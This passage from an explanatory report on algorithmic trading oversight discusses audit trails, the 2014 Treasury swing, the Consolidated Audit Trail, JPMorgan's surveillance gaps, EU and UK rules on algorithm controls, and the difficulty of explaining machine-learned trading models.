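| 10:04:12.312 | Exchange | Accepts C87 and numbers it X55 |
| 10:04:12.900 | Broker | Raises the price limit on C87 to $40.05 |
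| 10:04:13.050 | Exchange | X55 buys 200 shares at $40.04 |
| 10:04:14.000 | Broker | Cancels the remaining 100 shares |

An investigator who starts with the trade can follow the numbers from X55 to C87 to P1 and find the pension fund behind it. Principals can therefore use the records to answer the first of their questions, what the system did, almost completely, but only afterwards.

An audit trail can show that an algorithm raised its limit price by three cents, but not why. The algorithm may have fallen behind schedule, forecast a price rise or received a wrong price from a data feed, and all three would leave the same entry. To tell them apart, the firm must also have stored the algorithm's inputs and settings at that moment. A developer can then rerun the same version of the software and see which step raised the limit.

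The table also can't show what the algorithm would have done if the price had halved. Someone has to run the software to find that out, and old records make good test data. The table shows that the algorithm changed an order, but not who last edited its code. That should be in the firm's log of software changes, if it keeps one.

### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

On the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds, or Treasuries, fell from 2.02% to 1.86% in about six minutes. (A bond's yield falls when its price rises.) Five minutes later it was back at 1.99%, and no news explained either move.

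Staff from five public bodies, including the SEC, the CFTC and the Federal Reserve, investigated the swing, which had lasted 12 minutes. They published the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015) almost nine months later, on 13 July 2015.

The staff had order and trade records from CME's futures market and the two main electronic platforms where dealers and trading firms exchange Treasuries. The records identified the participants and gave times to the millisecond or better, so the staff could reconstruct which orders were waiting at any moment. They also obtained records for 12 ordinary days and four other volatile days to see what was unusual about 15 October.

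The comparison cleared up some suspicions. Firms that trade their own money, almost entirely by algorithm, did more than half of the day's trading, but their share was similar on the other 16 days. The staff checked several other possible causes:

| Possible cause | What the staff found |
|---|---|
| Economic news | Weak retail sales figures at 8:30 would normally have lowered the yield by about 0.02 points. It fell 0.11 points in 25 minutes, but the sharp swing began an hour after the news |
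| One huge or mistaken order | None. Two purchases of futures, worth about $300 million and $210 million, came early in the swing, but orders of that size were common on other days |
| Stop orders | Few triggered, and those traded close to their trigger prices |
| A large change in some group's holdings | Only modest changes during the swing |
| Too few waiting orders | Waiting orders for the ten-year bond were about a fifth of their usual level |
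| A flood of cancellations | A few firms that barely traded cancelled many orders far from the market price, which slowed the exchange's computers. The effect on prices is unknown |
| Firms trading with themselves | 14.9% of ten-year bond trading while prices rose, against 5.6% on the comparison days. The effect on prices is unknown |

The shortage of waiting orders helps explain why prices moved so far, but not what started the move. Trading firms had reduced the size of their orders over the hour before the swing. During it, banks quoted much worse prices and at times stopped offering bonds for sale on the platforms.

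The staff also looked at individual algorithms. A market maker that has sold too many bonds may buy some back as a hedge, which brings its position closer to zero. During the price rise, however, most of the trading firms' aggressive purchases made their existing positions larger. The staff concluded that these purchases were probably not hedges and that the firms were using several kinds of strategy. The staff could use the records to infer something about a purpose nobody wrote down, but they still could not say what had prompted the algorithms to buy.

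They found no single cause and did not determine what had triggered the move or its reversal. One possible clue is that several large orders to sell futures became visible at about 9:39, just as the rise ended. Traders could see only the ten price levels nearest the market on each side, and the rising price had brought these orders, which had been placed earlier, within that range.

The missing cause may not appear in the data the staff had, which did not include dealers' trades with their own customers or trades in interest-rate swaps and options. Some people in the market suspected that dealers had bought Treasuries to hedge options, which would have pushed yields down further, but the staff had little data to test this. There may also have been no single cause. With fewer orders waiting, many ordinary trades could together have produced the swing, as they did in the Flash Crash, according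 to some accounts.

Clock errors could also obscure which market moved first. Prices of Treasuries and their futures moved within about five milliseconds of each other. If futures moved first but the Treasury platform's clock was ten milliseconds slow, the records would show Treasuries moving first, and an investigator could blame the wrong market.

In 2020, Federal Reserve economists were still studying the day, and *Retrospective* (Harkrader and Puglia, 2020) examined what had happened in the market for mortgage-backed securities.

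### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Regulators now have a single audit trail for American shares and options, covering all exchanges and brokers. They used to gather trading data through questionnaires known as blue sheets, which became electronic in the late 1980s. Blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they miss the many child orders that never trade. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that individual markets had fuller trails, but combining them was slow and prone to error.

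The SEC first proposed a combined audit trail on 26 May 2010 (Uyeda, 2023), only 20 days after the Flash Crash, so work on the proposal had presumably begun before the crash. The SEC adopted the proposal in 2012 as Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). They reported that it was complete in July 2024, 14 years after the proposal.

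The CAT collects a record whenever someone creates, sends, receives, changes, cancels or fills an order. It links these records much like the invented ones above. It does not cover futures, so even a finished CAT would have held only part of the evidence on the Flash Crash, which began with E-mini futures. The CFTC receives a separate trail for futures.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has cost far more than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges and FINRA, which operate the CAT, initially budgeted more than $248 million for 2025. This is partly because the CAT took in 154 trillion records in 2024, while the original plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion a year. After the SEC and the operators took steps to save money, the 2026 budget was about $156 million.

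Who should pay for the CAT has been in dispute for years. Its operators first financed it with loans. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan to share the cost. CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023) reports that, according to the brokers' trade group SIFMA, the plan put more than 80% of the cost on brokers. A federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order in 2025. The SEC approved another funding model in March 2026, and opponents went back to court the same month.

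Privacy concerns have reduced the customer data the CAT holds. Under the original plan, it would have stored investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC dropped the most sensitive items in 2020 and most of the rest in 2025, and in January 2026 it ended all collection of customer details. The CAT still gives each customer a code, so an investigator can follow one customer's trades across several brokers but has to ask a broker who the customer is.

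Removing names does not satisfy some critics. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, defended people's right to trade "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing", in a statement quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*. That is a serious objection to a permanent record of everyone's orders. However, investigators need many innocent people's orders to explain a crash, and they can't know beforehand which day's orders they will need.

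Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 on 20 November 2026. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the CAT would continue, but the SEC would own and run it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would go on reporting substantially the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. SIFMA supports the proposal, which would relieve its members of the fees. Congress may be less willing to fund the trail in years when nothing has gone wrong.

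### Which algorithm sent the order?

EU trading records must identify the algorithm as well as the firm or client. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590, an investment firm that reports a trade must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that decided how to carry it out. A companion regulation, 2017/580, requires trading venues to keep the same information for orders, including those that are never executed. The firm chooses a code for each algorithm, must use it consistently and may not reuse it for another.

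A code like this would have helped Knight's staff trace the unwanted shares to SMARS. It probably would not have led them to the eighth server, because Knight believed all eight servers were running the same program.

An algorithm's identification code would have been even less useful at Two Sigma, because a model could keep the same code after someone had changed its parameters. An investigator would need to know both which model traded and which parameters it was using that day. A regulator also learns little from the code until the firm explains what the algorithm does.

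### The orders JPMorgan didn't check

JPMorgan had access to detailed records from exchanges but for years failed to load many of them into its surveillance software, which looks for signs of manipulation such as spoofing. Staff discovered the problem in June 2021 while connecting the bank to a new exchange. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2024), the gaps affected at least 30 trading venues around the world, and some went back to at least 2014.

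On one American futures exchange, the bank's surveillance software missed billions of order messages between 2014 and 2021, more than 99% of the total. The bank said that most of the missed messages came from three large algorithmic trading firms that used its access to the exchange. Such firms send far more messages than other customers, so the bank may have been monitoring most of its customers there even though it missed the ones that sent most of the orders.

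JPMorgan did not apply its quarterly check for missing data to data that came straight from exchanges. Staff assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" and needed no testing. But the fault was in how JPMorgan had set up its own systems to receive the data, so the exchange's records may well have been perfect.

A simple count would have revealed the missing data. If an exchange sends ten million messages in a day and the surveillance software loads 80,000, anyone can see that something is wrong without understanding spoofing. Without such a count, missing data is hard to notice, because orders that never reach the software cannot set off an alert. A compliance officer could easily take the lack of alerts as a sign that customers were behaving well.

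The bank's regulator was misinformed too. When JPMorgan settled an earlier spoofing case with the CFTC in September 2020, it told the agency that its systems now monitored trading on more than 40 exchanges. The bank says it did not know about the gaps at the time. Johnson (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement*, wrote that the promised improvements had "failed".

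Three regulators fined JPMorgan in 2024. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it $250 million, and the Federal Reserve fined it $98.2 million. The CFTC fined it $200 million but counted $100 million of the other two fines toward that amount, so the total was $448.2 million. The bank admitted the CFTC's findings on the size and causes of the gaps, which is unusual in an American settlement.

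The CFTC and the OCC ordered the bank to go back and check whether the gaps had hidden any manipulation, though the CFTC did not have to show that they had. The OCC's *Consent Order* also required an accurate list of trading venues, automatic comparisons with the venues' data, and a named person responsible for each repair. The Federal Reserve lifted its order in December 2025, and the OCC followed on 30 March 2026 without elaborating on its reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026).

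### How long did explanations take?

Measured from when each fault or event began, the times vary enormously:

| Case | Until someone at the firm found the cause | Until a regulator or the firm explained it publicly or to clients | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, 2022 | Under 15 minutes | 2 years | Little |
| Knight, 2012 | At most 13 days | 14 months | Who stopped the orders, and how |
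| Two Sigma, 2021–23 | 21 months | 38 months | Whether other staff made similar changes |
| AXA Rosenberg, 2007–09 | 26 months | 3 years | The exact cost |
| JPMorgan, 2014–21 | About 7 years | About 10 years | Whether the gaps hid misconduct |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Not applicable | 5 months | How much the large sale mattered |
| Treasuries, 2014 | Not applicable | 9 months | What started and reversed the move |

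The third column partly measures how long it takes to investigate a firm and negotiate a settlement. Citigroup's trader knew about the typing mistake two years before the regulators published their findings. The second column is a better guide to understanding, and the speeds in it seem to depend more on how visible the harm was than on how good the records were. Two Sigma's database contained every altered parameter for as long as the alteration lasted, but nobody compared them with the approved values.

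Regulators explained the two market-wide events sooner than most of the faults inside firms, but less conclusively. Someone at Knight or AXA Rosenberg could find the error in the program, whereas researchers were still arguing about the cause of the Flash Crash years later, even though they had much of the same data.

The table probably makes explanation look easier than it is, because it leaves out faults that nobody has found. A fault like AXA Rosenberg's could easily remain undiscovered until the firm replaces the software.

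### Does someone have to read the records?

Knight's staff did not read 97 emails that named the faulty component, and Two Sigma's engineers carried out requests without reviewing them. Cases like these suggest that records may help only when a firm assigns someone to read and question them.

Employees at AXA Rosenberg, JPMorgan and Citigroup found faults they had not been assigned to look for. AXA Rosenberg's employee was building a new risk model when he noticed the error in the old one, JPMorgan's staff were connecting to a new exchange, and Citigroup's trader was checking a colleague's work. A firm shouldn't rely on such luck, because the fault took more than two years to find at AXA Rosenberg and about seven at JPMorgan.

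Assigning someone to review the records is also not enough to restore understanding. JPMorgan had surveillance systems and people to run them, but those people could not question orders that never reached the systems. In the Treasury case, capable staff from five public bodies had months to study the data and still could not identify a cause.

Modern audit trails are also too large for anyone to read in full. The CAT's 154 trillion records in 2024 come to about 600 billion per trading day. At one record a second, it would take more than 20 million people eight hours to read a single day's records. In practice, someone has to decide what to search for, which requires some idea of what the records should contain.

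Firms that discovered problems themselves mostly did so by comparing what staff expected with what they saw. Software can make some of these comparisons every day, as Two Sigma's monitor eventually did. But whoever investigates a difference must also be able to question the developers and traders, because the records alone will rarely explain it.

Regulators studying a whole market have no approved version to compare it with. The Treasury staff instead compared 15 October with 16 other days, which showed them what was unusual that day but not what should have happened.

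## Do rules that require firms to understand their algorithms work?

An audit trail helps a firm explain its trading after something goes wrong. Regulators also require firms to know certain things about their algorithms in advance, though the rules differ considerably in who has to know and how much.

### What the rules ask people to know

The US Market Access Rule mostly requires brokers to have controls. Automatic checks must reject duplicate orders, orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders with an obviously wrong price or size. Only approved people may use the broker's trading systems, and its surveillance staff must receive trade reports immediately. At least once a year, the broker must follow a written procedure to review whether these controls are effective. The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

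A chief executive could truthfully sign this certificate without knowing what any of the firm's algorithms do. The certificate's reliability also depends on the review behind it, as Knight's defective certificate showed. The rule applies to brokers, so it did not cover the models that Two Sigma and AXA Rosenberg used to manage clients' money.

RTS 6 comes closer to requiring understanding. Its main duties match the four questions that a principal should be able to answer:

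| Question | What RTS 6 requires |
|---|---|
| What is the system doing? | Staff must monitor trading in real time |
| Why? | Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and stay in contact with people who know the details |
| What would it do in other conditions? | The firm must test algorithms before using them and after substantial updates, including for stressed markets |
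| Who changed it? | The firm must record each material change, when it happened, who made it and who approved it |

The second duty is the weakest match because someone can know how an algorithm works in general and still be unable to explain a particular trade.

RTS 6 requires firms to run a conformance test, which checks that the algorithm communicates correctly with the exchange. Firms must also test how the algorithm behaves, separately from their live trading. When the algorithm goes live, the firm must at first limit how much and where the algorithm can trade.

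Firms must also test their systems' capacity. Linklaters' *MiFID II*, a law firm's summary of the EU guidance, explains that a firm should be reasonably sure its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. A firm whose busiest day had 5 million messages must test with 10 million. This may be too low after a quiet six months, because a crash could easily bring 15 million. A capacity test doesn't show whether the orders are the right ones. Knight's router, for example, handled a flood of unwanted trades without breaking down. But a capacity test of Knight's position monitor might have revealed that it fell behind in heavy trading.

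The firm must assess its own compliance with RTS 6 once a year. Risk staff write a validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. A firm that buys an algorithm remains responsible for it and must know enough about the software to comply.

In the UK, banks and large investment firms must also consider SS5/18, the PRA's June 2018 statement of what it expects. The PRA based it on reviews of firms between 2014 and 2017, according to Mondaq's *Effective governance of algorithmic trading in wholesale markets*. The PRA expects the board to approve how the firm governs algorithmic trading, and a named senior manager to be responsible for it. Citigroup's London arm had been subject to SS5/18 for almost four years, and had received repeated warnings about its controls, when its trader entered the $444 billion basket.

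### What goes into an algorithm inventory

Mondaq reports that both British regulators regard a complete inventory as the foundation of good control. An invented entry for the algorithm that bought the pension fund's shares might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Fill client orders close to the day's volume-weighted average price |
| Intended behaviour | Trade no more than 10% of market volume in any five minutes, and stop when the order is filled |
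| Owner | Head of electronic execution |
| Approved users | Six named traders |
| Markets | US shares |
| Limits | $50,000 per child order and $20 million per parent order |

The second line is the most useful because it gives staff something to compare with what they see. If the algorithm suddenly accounts for 40% of the market's volume, or keeps buying after it has filled the order, anyone monitoring it can tell something is wrong without reading the code.

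An inventory compiled from memory will omit software that staff have forgotten. In 2012, Knight's staff would probably have left Power Peg off a list of the firm's current algorithms, but they might have found it by examining every program on the servers.

### Developers, black boxes and source code

RTS 6 requires compliance staff to learn something about software, while an American rule requires some algorithm developers to learn about trading. Since January 2017, FINRA has required these developers at its member firms to register as securities traders and pass an exam that covers trading and its regulation, not programming. The rule applies to people who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, and to those who supervise this work day to day.

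Registration may help when a developer doesn't realise that a strategy would be illegal. It would have done little to help Knight, because the technician who missed one of the eight servers probably would not have had to register, and knowing securities law would not have revealed the mistake.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, took another approach in its February 2025 rules for small investors who trade through algorithms. It calls an algorithm a "white box" if users can see its logic and reproduce it, and a "black box" if they can't. The provider of a black box must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on each algorithm. If the provider changes the logic, it must register the algorithm again with a new report.

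SEBI therefore accepts that some users will not understand the algorithms they use, and requires the provider to document them instead. Whether an algorithm is a black box or a white box depends on whether the customer can see its logic, not on how complex it is. Even a three-line rule for buying shares is a black box if the provider doesn't disclose it.

In 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required firms to keep their algorithms' source code and show it to the CFTC or the Department of Justice without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly because they feared leaks. In 2016, the CFTC revised the proposal so that it would need a subpoena or a vote by its commissioners to see the code. It withdrew the whole proposal in 2020.

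Access to code would probably have helped less than either side assumed. It would not have revealed Two Sigma's altered parameters or the server that Knight's technician missed. AXA Rosenberg's error was visible in the code, but an inspector would have had to find one missing conversion in a large program.

### What the FCA found in 2018 and 2025

The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* came out in February 2018, a month after RTS 6 took effect. Latham & Watkins' *FCA Sets Expectations on Algorithmic Trading* (2018) reports that firms were unsure at the time how far regulators expected them to go, particularly on the role of compliance staff. The FCA followed up in August 2025 with its review of ten principal trading firms, which trade their own money.

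Lincoln Daily News' *British watchdog tells computer traders to tighten controls* and Professional Adviser's *FCA flags algorithmic trading concerns* reported the main criticisms in 2018. Set beside the later review, they suggest a mixture of progress and repetition:

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms reviewed | About a dozen, including banks, fund managers and principal trading firms | Ten principal trading firms |
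| Identifying algorithms | Some firms had no suitable way to identify their algorithmic trading | Most had complete inventories, but some did not list who could operate each algorithm |
| Testing | Some could not show that they had tested their systems and that these worked properly | Most carried out the required conformance tests, but some simulations were unsophisticated or covered few market conditions |
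| Risk of market abuse and other misconduct | Needed more attention | Some firms still looked for it mainly after trading, not during testing |

The FCA also concluded in 2025 that firms' self-assessments had improved since 2018 and that most firms understood the requirements better. This is the best available evidence that RTS 6 has worked, but it is fairly weak. The 2025 review covered a different group of firms from the earlier reviews, which the FCA did before RTS 6 applied. The FCA also began the 2025 review by reading the self-assessments, and a firm can get better at writing these without understanding its algorithms better.

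After seven years of the rule, some firms' self-assessments still left out whole parts of it, including the training of compliance staff and the outsourcing of technology. The FCA found weaknesses in understanding in similar areas, where some compliance staff had limited technical knowledge and some firms did not understand how vendors had developed their algorithms. The published findings don't show whether the firms with these weaknesses also had the incomplete self-assessments.

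All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, but some compliance staff also had a weak understanding of these controls. In some cases, nobody had clearly recorded who was responsible for them. If someone proposed raising a limit that works well today, there might be no obvious person to decide and nobody in compliance who understood it well enough to object.

Other firms did much better. At some, compliance staff discussed new algorithms with the developers before release and challenged them on how the software would behave in the market. Some firms sent small pilot trades and examined the results closely. Others checked whether staff had wrongly classed a material change as minor, a sensible precaution because a developer in a hurry has a reason to call a change minor.

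Another solution was to have a senior manager approve every change, however small. This could work at a firm that makes few changes. But if developers make 40 a week and each takes ten minutes to consider properly, the manager will spend about 350 hours a year on approvals, or almost nine working weeks. A manager without that much time may approve requests without reading them.

The FCA responded mildly. It gave every firm individual feedback and asked some for attestations, which are formal statements that a firm has done or will do something. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, shows that the regulator asked two firms for attestations and had made no further data requests since the review, although only about a month had passed.

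Grant Thornton's *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls* describes the FCA's 2025 review as drawing on both the PRA's statement SS5/18 and the European rule RTS 6. The FCA's published findings mention only RTS 6, so the review is better evidence about that rule than about SS5/18.

### ESMA's briefing and the exercise behind it

EU supervisors were less satisfied with pre-trade controls than the FCA was. ESMA and the national regulators jointly examined how investment firms used these controls and found that practices were often inconsistent and "not always robust", according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

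CMS dates the exercise to 2022, but Linklaters dates it to 2024, after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares. The later date is probably right, since ESMA announced the exercise in January 2024. CMS may have given the year of the crash, which was part of the market fall that Citigroup's mistaken order set off.

The FCA's finding about ten British firms may therefore not apply to the wider industry. Principal trading firms risk their own money and depend on their software for nearly everything, so they may well have better limits than a typical broker or bank. The two sets of supervisors may also have used different standards.

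ESMA published its briefing in February 2026 to make national supervision more consistent. ESMA (2026) describes it as non-binding, so firms' duties still come from RTS 6 and the law behind it. But several passages make it harder for firms to meet those duties with vague answers.

Here, a trading strategy means decision logic that pursues a defined objective, such as market making or arbitrage. A firm has to be able to tell its strategies apart and test each one. Without a definition like this, a firm could label 40 different programs "market making" and report that it had tested its strategy.

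The briefing also treats any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risks as a material change, which the firm must approve, record and time-stamp. Two Sigma's parameter changes would have met this definition.

A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to monitor, suspend or stop it without the supplier's consent. A contract can give the firm that power immediately, but the firm needs longer to learn when to use it, and the supplier may not want to share its methods.

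ESMA treats hard blocks as compulsory and strongly recommends soft blocks. Traders, risk managers, compliance staff and technologists should set the limits together and justify them with data. Firms should also record how often each control is triggered. These records could reveal a limit so high that it never blocks anything, or a warning so frequent that traders have stopped reading it.

### The 2026 warning to British banks

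The FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision*, published on 2 November 2026, lists algorithmic trading controls among the key areas for improving the resilience of firms and markets. Its findings come from the FCA's supervision of large banks, the banks' internal audits, and problems that had already occurred.

*FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the FCA had identified failures that led to undetected gaps in monitoring and to unintended trading positions. JPMorgan and Knight had the same kinds of failure. The warning also covered data management and operational resilience, so faulty algorithms may not have caused all of the failures. Still, these banks had been subject to RTS 6 and SS5/18 for about eight years, and some evidently did not know what their systems were monitoring or buying.

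### Paperwork or useful questions?

Critics of such rules can point out that much of what supervisors check is documentation. In 2025 the FCA criticised firms for out-of-date policies and for self-assessments that did not refer to key documents, and it criticised some firms for having no formal testing policy even though they were testing their algorithms. A firm can also have an excellent policy that nobody follows, and a supervisor who reads only the documents will prefer that firm to one that tests its algorithms without a formal policy.

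The paperwork has a reasonable defence. If a firm's testing depends on one careful engineer who has never written down her method, the testing may stop when she leaves. A written procedure also lets an auditor check whether staff followed it. At some of the ten firms, outside auditors reviewed the self-assessment, and the FCA found that these reviews often led to recommendations the firm had to carry out.

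Whether a rule produces paper or knowledge seems to depend largely on how a firm reads the question. The same duty can lead to either:

| Duty | An answer that satisfies a form | A question that could uncover a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | The firm has a limit | Has someone tried to exceed it with every type of order? |
| Records of changes | Every change has a completed ticket | Do the live settings match the approved ones? |
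| Inventory | The list is complete | Does it match the programs on the servers? |
| Monitoring | The surveillance software is running | Did it receive as many messages as the exchange sent? |
| Compliance knowledge | All compliance staff attended the training | Can they say what the algorithm does if a price feed stops? |

The first four questions in the right-hand column would have had a good chance of exposing the faults at Everbright, Two Sigma, Knight and JPMorgan. Hindsight makes them easier to write, but the person asking does not need to know where the fault is, and most of the questions have a clear yes-or-no answer.

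The last question is harder to judge because "general understanding" is vague. A general understanding is probably enough to challenge a design. Somebody who knew only Waddell & Reed's 9% rule could have asked what would happen if volume suddenly jumped. But it is not enough to find a coding error. A compliance officer at AXA Rosenberg could have described the Risk Model and the Optimizer accurately without suspecting that one was processing the other's figures incorrectly.

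Advisers expect supervisors to check more closely whether firms' controls work. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* reads the ESMA briefing as a shift to asking firms "can you prove they work?", and Reed Smith's *FCA outlines focus areas for buy side and sell side firms* tells clients to expect the FCA to test whether their frameworks work in practice. Both advisers sell advice on regulation, so they have an interest in predicting tougher supervision. But if they are right, trading firms will have more reason to ask the questions in the right-hand column.

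The public cases cannot show how much good the rules do, because they leave out the bad algorithms that a compliance officer stopped from going live by asking a question. Regulators could test this better than anyone by checking whether the firms with the most thorough self-assessments later had fewer incidents, but none seems to have published such a comparison.

On present evidence, requiring firms to test their algorithms, record changes and keep an inventory seems more useful than requiring them to have a general understanding, because someone can check the results against the actual software. The requirement to understand still matters because if a test shows that an algorithm trades ten times as much as expected, somebody outside the trading desk has to know enough to reject a bad explanation.

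The FCA's chief executive has questioned how far firms can be expected to understand their algorithms. In *Renaissance at market speed*, Rathi (2026) told traders that people cannot approve every decision at market speed, and asked what good practice looks like when nobody may be "even able to understand why certain trading decisions are taken". He tentatively suggested identifying the risks beforehand, monitoring results for unexpected behaviour and being ready to respond quickly. A firm could do much of this without being able to explain its trades, but the rule the FCA enforces still requires compliance staff to know, at least in general terms, how the firm's algorithms work.

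## Do the lessons hold for systems that learn?

Rathi's question is hardest to answer when software works out its own trading rule. Most of the failures described so far began with something a person wrote or typed, such as a reused flag at Knight, a missing conversion at AXA Rosenberg or a number in the wrong field at Citigroup. Even at Two Sigma, where software had calculated the models' parameters, the trouble started when a person changed them.

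### Trading rules that nobody wrote

In ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge*, Christian Borch, the sociologist who studied Tyler Capital with Min, divides trading algorithms into two generations. In the first, programmers turn a trader's idea into "if this happens, do that" instructions. In the second, which firms began adopting in the mid-2010s, people choose the type of model and select and clean the data, but the software develops the strategy.

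A first-generation rule might be to buy a share if its price has risen 1% in the past hour on twice the usual volume. To build a second-generation model, a developer might collect 40 measurements of the share for every minute of the past five years, or nearly 500,000 sets of figures. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters until its forecasts of the next ten minutes fit that history as closely as possible. A small neural network for this job, with two layers of 100 units between the inputs and the forecast, has 14,301 parameters. Staff can look at every parameter, but none corresponds to a reason such as "volume was unusually high".

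The CFTC once wanted access to trading firms' source code. With a system that learns, an inspector would find the network's layout and training procedure in that code, but neither would explain a particular trade.

*Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (Borch, 2022) compares the two generations using 213 interviews with people involved in automated trading. Borch found that with some kinds of machine learning, firms lack insight into how and why the system produces its rules. Their lack of knowledge also becomes a different kind of risk, particularly when market conditions change dramatically.

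That fits the difference between the two examples. Someone can read the hand-written rule and work out what it would do if the price rose 30% in an hour, even if that has never happened. The network will produce a forecast for a 30% rise, but if the training data contained nothing like it, the forecast could be almost anything. Staff can test the network on invented data, but they have to think of the right conditions to try.

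What a learned model is doing now is no harder to see, because its orders look like any others, but it may be harder to say who changed the model. Suppose a firm retrains its model every night and requires approval for any change that moves the forecasts by more than 5%. If each night's training moves them by 1% in the same direction, no single change needs approval, but after 50 nights the forecasts have moved by about 50%. ESMA's 2026 briefing warns about this kind of gradual recalibration. The firm could catch it by comparing each night's model with the last approved version instead of the previous night's, so that the sixth night's model would need approval.

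Borch also points out that firms lose some of their usual ways of controlling traders when an algorithm does the trading. His example is Nick Leeson, whose unauthorised trading brought down the British bank Barings in 1995. A bank can write a trader's contract precisely and tie his bonus to the results it wants, but neither has any effect on an algorithm. The nearest equivalent is the score the training program tries to raise. If the score counts only profit, the program may find a strategy that is profitable because it is manipulative, even if no one intended it.

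### The best model a fund never used

Many managers have dealt with this problem by refusing to use models they can't explain. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on 182 interviews, 45 of them with people who had applied machine learning to trading, investment or risk management. A modeller at a large British hedge fund described a model that had done extremely well in a ten-year backtest, a simulation of how it would have traded in the past. He called it "the best we had ever done". Senior managers turned the model down because nobody could explain where its predictions came from.

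A good backtest is weaker evidence than it looks because a model can fit random patterns in old data that won't recur, which is called overfitting. Twelve of the 45 interviewees raised overfitting as a risk.

Suppose a firm tests strategies that have no real ability to predict prices. Each one's return varies by chance, typically by 10 percentage points a year, and averages zero in the long run. Over a ten-year backtest, chance will typically move a strategy's average return by about 3.2 points (10 ÷ √10). The firm keeps only the best:

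| Worthless strategies tested | Typical return of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% a year |
| 10 | 4.9% a year |
| 100 | 7.9% a year |
| 1,000 | 10.2% a year |

A training program in effect tries a huge number of strategies, so a good ten-year record alone does not show that it has found a real pattern. The standard remedy is to test the finished model on data not used in training. But if the firm rejects 50 models after testing them on that data and accepts the 51st, it has begun to overfit to the test data as well.

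An explanation of why a model works provides a different kind of evidence. If a model buys shares just before index funds have to buy them, staff can check whether the funds really buy then, and they will know to stop using the model when the funds change their methods. But people are good at inventing plausible stories about random patterns. A test on new data is probably better evidence that a model works, while an explanation is more useful for predicting when it might stop working.

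The fund's managers were fairly typical. According to Hansen and Borch, the asset managers Man Group and BlackRock also shelved models they found too opaque, and most traders and portfolio managers were uncomfortable with complex models they could not understand. Fewer firms were fully committed to such models. The interviews ended in 2020, so attitudes may have changed. The University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), which announces Borch's new book, still describes trading systems as becoming opaque even to their designers.

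Opacity matters less when a mistake does little harm and a person checks the result. The risk team at the clearing arm of a large European bank used a neural network to look for unusual trading by its clients, many of them high-frequency firms. The team's head gave the example of a client that normally makes one trade a second and suddenly makes 10,000. He said the network would catch this but the bank's older statistical models would not, and the team would phone the client to ask whether something was wrong. A false alarm would therefore lead only to an unnecessary phone call. A simple count of trades would also catch such an extreme case, so the network is more useful for subtler changes.

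### What does an explanation of a neural network contain?

Firms that do use complex models often use other software to explain them. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the FCA, found that 81% of firms using AI applied at least one method of explaining their models. The second most popular method, which 64% used, was Shapley values, which divide a model's forecast among its inputs.

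Suppose a model uses a share's recent return and its trading volume, and forecasts a rise of 0.9%. The software works out what the model would forecast without one or both inputs, usually by replacing them with typical values:

| Inputs the model has | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Recent return only | 0.2% |
| Volume only | 0.1% |
| Both | 0.9% |

The return contributes 0.2 points if the software adds it first and 0.8 points (0.9 − 0.1) if the software adds it second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.5 points. The same calculation gives 0.4 points for volume, and the two values add up to the full forecast. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations, so the software normally estimates the values from a sample.

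Shapley values can show when a model should be questioned, for example when an earnings forecast depends mostly on the day of the week. But the table shows that the two inputs have far more effect together than separately, and the values of 0.5 and 0.4 hide this. The values also do not show whether the pattern is real, or what the model would forecast if volume were ten times higher.

Svetlova and Arnoldi, who interviewed 22 people about AI in finance, use the term "causal ignorance" for one kind of gap in what users can learn from such models. Traditional financial models started from a theory about why prices move, so their users at least knew which theory might be wrong, but machine-learned models mostly have no such theory.

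*Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* (Borch and Min, 2022) describes one trading firm's attempt to explain the predictions of its deep neural network, a network with many layers. Borch and Min describe the work as an interaction between people and the machine, in which the staff thought about the system partly in human terms and about people partly in machine terms. They compare it to companionship between different species. The comparison may be apt, since a dog's owner can learn to predict the dog fairly well without knowing how its brain works. Such knowledge is less reliable in unfamiliar situations, such as a market crash.

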